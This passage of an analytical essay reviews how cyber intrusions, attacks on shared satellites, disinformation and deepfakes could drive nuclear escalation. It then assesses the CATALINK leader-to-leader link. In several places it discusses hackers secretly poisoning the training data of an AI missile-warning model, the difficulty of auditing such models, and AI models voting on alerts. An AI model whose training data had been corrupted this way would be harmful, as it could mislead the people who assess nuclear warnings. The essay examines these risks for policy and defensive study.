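An intrusion can also cause trouble when nobody is planning an attack. A state that discovers an intruder in its NC3 can't easily tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing to strike, and in a crisis it may assume a strike is coming.

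Lindsay was less hostile to digital technology than Leveson, and thought it could improve sensors, authentication and error detection. To limit the damage from an intrusion, he recommended backups and a variety of designs, so that one flaw could not disable everything. But each addition creates more of the interactions that worried Leveson. A simple backup of a different design might satisfy both of them. Some workshop participants thought this was realistic, and Hayes and colleagues report a suggestion that engineers could build radically simpler systems for reaching nuclear forces even during an attack.

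### The case for modernising anyway

Leaving old systems alone is not safe either. Hayes and colleagues warn that ageing equipment may become impossible to repair before replacements are ready. The threats have also changed. Hays points out that the United States has depended on a few large satellites, while China and Russia have been developing weapons to attack them. Older analogue equipment is less exposed to some cyberattacks, but it loses some of that protection once engineers connect it to digital parts.

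Software could even help with the problems Leveson described. One view at the workshop was that outsiders might be shocked by how little ability there was to model NC3 systems and the ways they could fail. Better simulations might reveal a dangerous interaction before a crisis. Hays also rates using AI to monitor equipment and predict maintenance needs as low risk.

This is a persuasive case for tools that advise a repair crew, since a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary inspection, but it is less persuasive for tools that act on the live system. Hays suggests that AI could reroute messages around damaged or jammed links, but also warns that automatic rerouting might leave out some of the people who should be making the decision. That could happen even if every link were working perfectly, so it would be the same kind of accident as the Mars lander's.

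In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) go further in favour of new technology. Their study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, draws on interviews with 32 experts. They object that the United States plans to spend $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion modernising its nuclear forces as a whole, largely to replace Cold War designs. Like Leveson, they think weaknesses emerge from whole networks of people and machines. They conclude that the country needs more innovation, partly because commercial satellites and phone data have made secrecy a poorer defence. Among other things, they propose a development unit modelled on the Space Development Agency, whose motto means "Always Faster". Hays puts resilience ahead of speed, which seems wiser for a system whose mistakes may be impossible to undo.

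Shaw and colleagues also suggest having several different AI models vote on whether a warning is real. If three models each gave false alarms 1% of the time and their errors were independent, at least two would give a false alarm at once about 0.03% of the time. But real data is scarce, as Kania pointed out, so developers would need artificial data. Models trained on the same simulations could make the same mistakes, and voting would then help much less. The experts interviewed take such ideas seriously, but the interviews don't establish that the ideas would work.

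### Does the reasoning apply to learned systems?

Leveson's way of analysing accidents applies well to machine learning. Engineers can ask what the rest of the system would do if a model were wrong without understanding everything inside the model. Her complete ban is harder to defend, because a model that flags a worn antenna requires much less trust than one that identifies a missile attack.

The newer studies give Leveson considerable support on the second kind of model. Hays explains that the core American nuclear satellites must pass a formal certification process meant to ensure that they perform exactly as intended. He says that commercial and AI-enhanced systems strain this process, and that the military is deploying new networks faster than it can work out how to certify them. He wants AI whose reasoning commanders can understand and independent reviewers can audit, but concedes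 that this may get harder as AI becomes more capable. Shaw and colleagues add that AI can fail in unpredictable ways, which makes it harder for people to step in. Neither study shows how to give a learned warning system the assurance Leveson demanded. Hays says the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI at the critical decision points in NC3.

Lindsay's argument depends on secrecy, not on the type of software, so it needs little change. A state that had secretly corrupted the training data of an opponent's warning model would again have an advantage it could not reveal. The opponent might take longer to find and repair the weakness, since engineers might have to retrain the model instead of correcting a few lines of code. But the attacker would struggle to predict how the corrupted model would behave in a real crisis, so it would have even less reason to trust its estimate of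 the chance of retaliation.

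## How could a damaged or deceived command system lead to nuclear war, and what remedy was proposed?

Lindsay worried most about secret intrusions. Other papers in the project dealt with damage that the victim would notice at once but might misunderstand, because losing a satellite or a radio link in a conventional war can look like the start of a nuclear war.

### Attacks on shared systems

Many satellites, radars and communication links serve nuclear and conventional forces at the same time, an overlap known as entanglement. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, considers how this could turn a conventional war between the United States and either Russia or China into a nuclear one. (James Acton is co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.)

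Suppose American forces destroy a Chinese early warning satellite because it can detect their conventional missiles. The Americans plan no nuclear attack, but China has lost part of its nuclear warning system. Its leaders can't tell whether the Americans wanted to win the conventional battle or to hide an approaching nuclear strike. If they suspect a nuclear strike and think they could lose their arsenal, they may prepare to use it, or use it. Acton calls the strike on the satellite an "incidental attack" because the harm to nuclear command is a side effect.

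Acton gives four reasons why the danger was growing. Conventional and cyber weapons were getting better at hitting command systems, and militaries were relying more on shared equipment. The United States had cut back on spare systems after the Cold War to save money. The United States, Russia and China all envisaged non-nuclear attacks on command systems in their war plans.

Acton thinks the risk over the next decade or two will depend on politics, technology, military doctrine, and what states do, alone or together, to reduce it. Technology will probably increase the risk, sometimes indirectly. For example, missile warning radars can barely detect long-range hypersonic gliders, so satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russian satellites that may have had no role in a conventional war would gain one, and American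 commanders would have a new reason to destroy them.

Doctrine is harder to predict and involves trade-offs. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states, so in a war there the United States would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to buy time for reinforcements. Stationing more troops in the region would reduce the need for those strikes but would provoke Russia.

Acton thought treaties would be exceptionally difficult in the political climate of 2019. The simplest remedy was to make military staffs aware of the problem. Some invented figures show why this might help. Suppose leaders put the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at 2%, and an enemy planning one would blind their satellite 95% of the time. If they think an enemy fighting a purely conventional war would do so only 10% of the time, losing the satellite should raise their estimate of a nuclear strike to about 16%.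 If they know that such attacks are a normal part of conventional war and would happen 60% of the time, their estimate should rise only to about 3%. They would still have to judge any later alarm without the satellite.

### What a frightened government does next

Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, looks more closely at how the victim might react. A government that fears for its arsenal may raise its alert level, move its weapons out of their bases, switch on emergency communications or let lower-ranking officers launch. Each step makes the arsenal harder to destroy, but a higher alert raises the risk of an accidental launch, and delegation raises the risk of an unauthorised one. An enemy watching these steps may also conclude that a nuclear attack is coming and strike first.

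Even modest damage to NC3 might look like the start of a disarming strike, because an attacker could gain by delaying orders just long enough to destroy the missiles. NC3 also offers fewer targets than the weapons do. Press thought the United States probably had only a few dozen critical NC3 sites, compared with hundreds of targets connected with its missiles, bombers and submarines. More accurate weapons and better sensors were making such sites easier to destroy everywhere, and AI was already helping analysts to sift the data and identify targets. AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if no state used it in its own NC3.

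Press was most worried about weaker nuclear powers. A state that wants only to retaliate needs to get one simple order through. Pakistan, North Korea and Russia also threaten to use nuclear weapons to halt a conventional defeat, and carrying out that threat demands much more of a command system. They would have to follow the battle after days or weeks of bombing, know which of their weapons had survived, order a limited strike, judge its results and still be able to negotiate. They might therefore start taking risks after much less damage than a state that wants only to retaliate.

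The United States usually opens its wars by attacking radars, military communications and leaders. Press concluded that it would be "surprising" if a major conventional war in Korea did not go nuclear. He considered the risks in the Baltic and the western Pacific lower but still serious.

The evidence for this strong claim is indirect. The American campaigns since 1991 that Press had in mind were against states without nuclear weapons, so they show how the United States fights but not how a nuclear-armed state would respond to such a campaign. India and Pakistan fought for a few days in May 2025 without using nuclear weapons, but that conflict was far smaller than the wars Press describes.

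There is also a military case for deliberately attacking an enemy's NC3. Jones (2019), in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, argues that disabling it could prevent or limit an expected nuclear strike but could also provoke unforeseen responses. If the enemy was not in fact about to fire, the attack would have no such benefit and might give it a reason to launch.

### Losing contact

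Once fighting has started, leaders need communications to restrain their own forces and to bargain with the enemy. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, therefore warns that cutting an enemy's links raises the risk of uncontrolled escalation. He asserts this more than he demonstrates it, but the other papers help explain how it could happen. When an attack cuts a government off from its forces, commanders who already have permission to fire must act on whatever they can see locally. A leader who wants to stop can't reach them or reliably tell the enemy that a ceasefire is on offer. Russia's Perimeter system is a worrying case because, by Yarynich's account, loss of contact with the leadership was one of the three conditions for its crew to send a launch order.

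Bracken's evidence comes from 11 September 2001, when a small, non-nuclear attack badly disrupted communications without being aimed at them. By Bracken's account, officers at NORAD took 14 minutes to get someone from the civil aviation authority onto an emergency conference call, and the person who joined knew nothing about emergency procedures. In a missile attack, warning and briefing an American president and getting a decision might take about as long.

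President George W. Bush's aircraft was also sent to refuel at a Louisiana air base where crews had been loading live nuclear weapons onto bombers for an unrelated exercise. According to a 2016 news account that Bracken cites, Vladimir Putin wanted to ask Bush why American forces were going on higher alert, but the White House could not connect the call.

These events strongly support the first part of the argument, because communications failed in ways no planner had expected when another nuclear power had a good reason to call. But nothing escalated, so they can't show how often a breakdown leads to war. Bracken mainly concluded that realistic practice matters more than better software, and he complained that exercises avoided politically embarrassing situations like this one.

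Bracken wanted planners to distinguish attacks meant to cut communications from those that would cut them by accident, and to estimate the damage in advance, much as they now estimate civilian casualties. He did not propose a ban on attacking communications. This analysis would help political leaders who might otherwise approve a "conventional" attack without realising what it would do to an enemy's nuclear command. It would do less to reassure the enemy, who would see the damage without knowing what the planners had intended.

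### False information

The October 2018 workshop asked whether social media posts could have similar effects even if nothing was damaged. Participants first heard how online campaigns had spread vaccine scares, antisemitic abuse and gang violence. Small groups then developed four fictional crises set in 2021, each of which needed a "circuit breaker" to stop it before it led to nuclear war.

The organisers assumed that no commander would launch because of social media alone, though they admitted that this might be wrong. They thought a post could still sway an uncertain assessment. That influence can matter a great deal, because leaders who already expect an attack will find a false alarm much easier to believe.

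The Nautilus Institute counted six real incidents in the Asia-Pacific between August 2017 and January 2018. Three, in September, November and December 2017, involved signs that the United States might be preparing to attack North Korea. One of these was a fake order to evacuate American civilians from South Korea, which US forces there quickly contradicted. In the other three, one in August 2017 and two in January 2018, social media amplified false alarms of a nuclear attack and terrified large numbers of people. The institute does not say that any of the six misled an early warning centre, but it reports that staff at US Strategic Command could see Twitter feeds on their monitors next to missile tracks, so a false post could reach them.

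One of the hypothetical crises begins with Taiwan declaring independence. China blockades the island, and American and Chinese forces start fighting. Then a rumour spreads across China that the United States has put nuclear weapons back in Taiwan and that Chinese missile units are about to attack them. American analysts report that the rumour may be partly true, because they have detected fire orders and seen launchers dispersing. They can't tell whether the missiles are nuclear, since China uses the same communications for nuclear and conventional missiles.

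Satellite data then indicate two launches, apparently towards Guam and Okinawa. Oddly, nobody in China has posted about seeing them. Either the censors have removed the posts or the satellite is wrong, and the president has minutes to decide. As a circuit breaker, the group proposed that China shut down nationalist posts at home and send word through trusted intermediaries that the missiles were conventional and would land in the sea.

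The scenario illustrates well how entanglement and rumour could reinforce each other. It can't show that such a crisis is likely, because the organisers asked for stories that led to the brink of nuclear war.

The workshop concluded that people, organisations and even states might use social media to try to provoke a nuclear attack on their enemies, and would probably reach some of those who assess warnings or make decisions. The evidence came from other fields. For example, 1,631 Twitter accounts had produced more than two-thirds of a wave of antisemitic tweets aimed at journalists. In 2014, hoaxers had invented a terrorist attack, using edited CNN screenshots and copies of television stations' websites. These cases show that a small group can reach a large audience, but warning officers may be harder to deceive than the public because they also have radar and satellite data.

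### Deepfakes since 2025

The workshop also warned that once deepfakes were common, a human check might not be enough to identify false posts. The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025 was an early test. The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025) describes a deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that one convincing deepfake reached mainstream news debates before anyone debunked it. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* describes another, viewed more than 344,000 times on Facebook, in which Trump accused India of breaking the ceasefire and warned of nuclear conflict.

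Much of the deception needed no AI. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Missiles and misinformation* found that people also passed off old footage as new, and that a single false claim that Karachi's port had been destroyed got two million views in a week. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) reported that Indian television channels broadcast unverified stories as breaking news.

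The workshop had distinguished between posts that mislead warning staff directly and posts that make it politically harder for a government to hold back. The evidence from 2025 is about the second danger. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* (2026) reports that SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, later concluded that the conflict could have "easily spiralled", possibly into a nuclear clash. None of these accounts shows a fake entering a nuclear warning system.

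Drollette's *Introduction* (2026) describes a closer case of a state using disinformation for nuclear purposes. It summarises research by Polina Sinovets, who argues that Russia used deepfakes and other falsehoods in October 2022 to accuse Ukraine of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. According to Sinovets, Putin wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies, and to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. This differs from the workshop's fear that someone would trick another country into attacking. Drollette also introduces three hypothetical scenarios by Herbert Lin in which AI-made falsehoods contribute to nuclear escalation.

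### CATALINK, a last-resort link between leaders

In all these routes to war, leaders might want to stop but have no trustworthy way to say so. The October 2019 workshop developed a proposed remedy, CATALINK, from an idea by Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google. CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines, which may depend on equipment that a war would destroy. The Nautilus Institute quotes Ashton Carter, later the American defence secretary, who pointed out in 1987 that the Washington-Moscow hotline could work in a nuclear war only if both sides spared each other's capitals.

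One of the workshop's scenarios involved AI directly. A NATO aircraft accidentally fires missiles at Russian forces in Kaliningrad. As Russia raises its alert level, an American AI warning system reports a growing chance of a nuclear attack. Engineers then learn that Russian hackers may have corrupted its training data, but they can't find out in time whether the warning is false. The leaders need another way to ask each other what is happening.

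Each leader would have a "puck", a small, tough computer that encrypts and sends short text messages and perhaps images. Its designers wanted it to be as simple as possible, with open designs for everything from the software to the processor. Its core operating software would be seL4, whose code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. Leaders or their staff would exchange encryption keys in person before any crisis.

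The pucks would connect through the Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System (ROCCS), a mesh network. Messages could take many routes between relays, so losing a few relays would not cut the connection. The network could use radio, satellites, fibre-optic cables or relays on ships, which the workshop thought most likely to survive. It would always be on, partly because emergency equipment that nobody uses tends to fail. Constant encrypted traffic would also hide when leaders were talking.

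Workshop participants thought that good equipment would be useless without agreed procedures. A puck would have to stay close to the leader at all times, as the American nuclear codes do. Staff would test the link daily and rehearse with their foreign counterparts. States would agree how quickly to reply, because silence could cause alarm. They would also prepare translated messages, including codes to warn that someone had compromised the system.

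Those prepared messages matter because CATALINK is slow. Starting the puck and writing, sending, decrypting and reading a message would take about ten minutes at best. A question and an answer would take about 20 minutes, while the entire American sequence for launching on warning takes 17 to 23 minutes. CATALINK would therefore be of limited use for checking an alarm when missiles appear to be in the air. It looks much more useful in the slower crises that Acton and Press describe, or for ending a war that has already begun.

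### Would leaders trust it and use it?

A government might suspect that a rival had hidden a weakness in the puck. The designers reply that every state could inspect the code and build its own pucks from parts it trusts. This is a good answer for the puck, but it is less convincing for the network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* accepts that states would have to share ownership of ROCCS and agree on its maintenance. Encryption would keep messages secret even if a rival helped run the network, but it could not guarantee their delivery.

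The institute also argues that exchanging keys in person protects against deepfakes, since an impostor would have to steal a leader's key. But a real leader could still lie, and a denial alone is weak evidence because a government planning a surprise attack would deny it just as an innocent one would. The 2019 workshop suggested sending evidence, such as an image of a radar track, to show that an attack was an accident. This could help if the other side could verify it.

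Adoption is another difficulty, because a link needs at least two willing states. The institute replies that the system would be valuable even if only a few joined. It lists eight official hotlines among the nine nuclear-armed states, which form 36 possible pairs. Some of the missing pairs are close allies who can talk easily, but the list also omits North Korea, where Press thought escalation most likely.

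The hardest problem may be persuading leaders to use CATALINK, because a better device will not remove political obstacles to a call. In one of the workshop's scenarios, the American and Chinese leaders both want to negotiate, but neither will call first for fear of looking weak. Rehearsals could make a call seem more routine, though participants saw a tension between reserving the system for emergencies and using it often enough to feel comfortable with it. The failed call of September 2001 is the best real example in CATALINK's favour, because Putin apparently wanted to talk and the equipment was the obstacle.

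### Progress by 2026

For the 2020 plan, the Nautilus Institute estimated that producing a first puck within a year would cost $10 million to $12 million, and that developing the network and launching it with nine to fourteen states within two years would cost roughly another $20 million.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (May 2026), the system is still a proposal. Prototype code is public, and the design has gained a third part, the "broker", which chooses a route for each message. The Swiss and German foreign ministries provide money and political support. The institute now aims to produce a blueprint that states would use to build their own devices. It held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026 to interest possible supporters. The brief names no state that has adopted CATALINK, and it describes the confidence-building measures that would follow "once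 states express interest".
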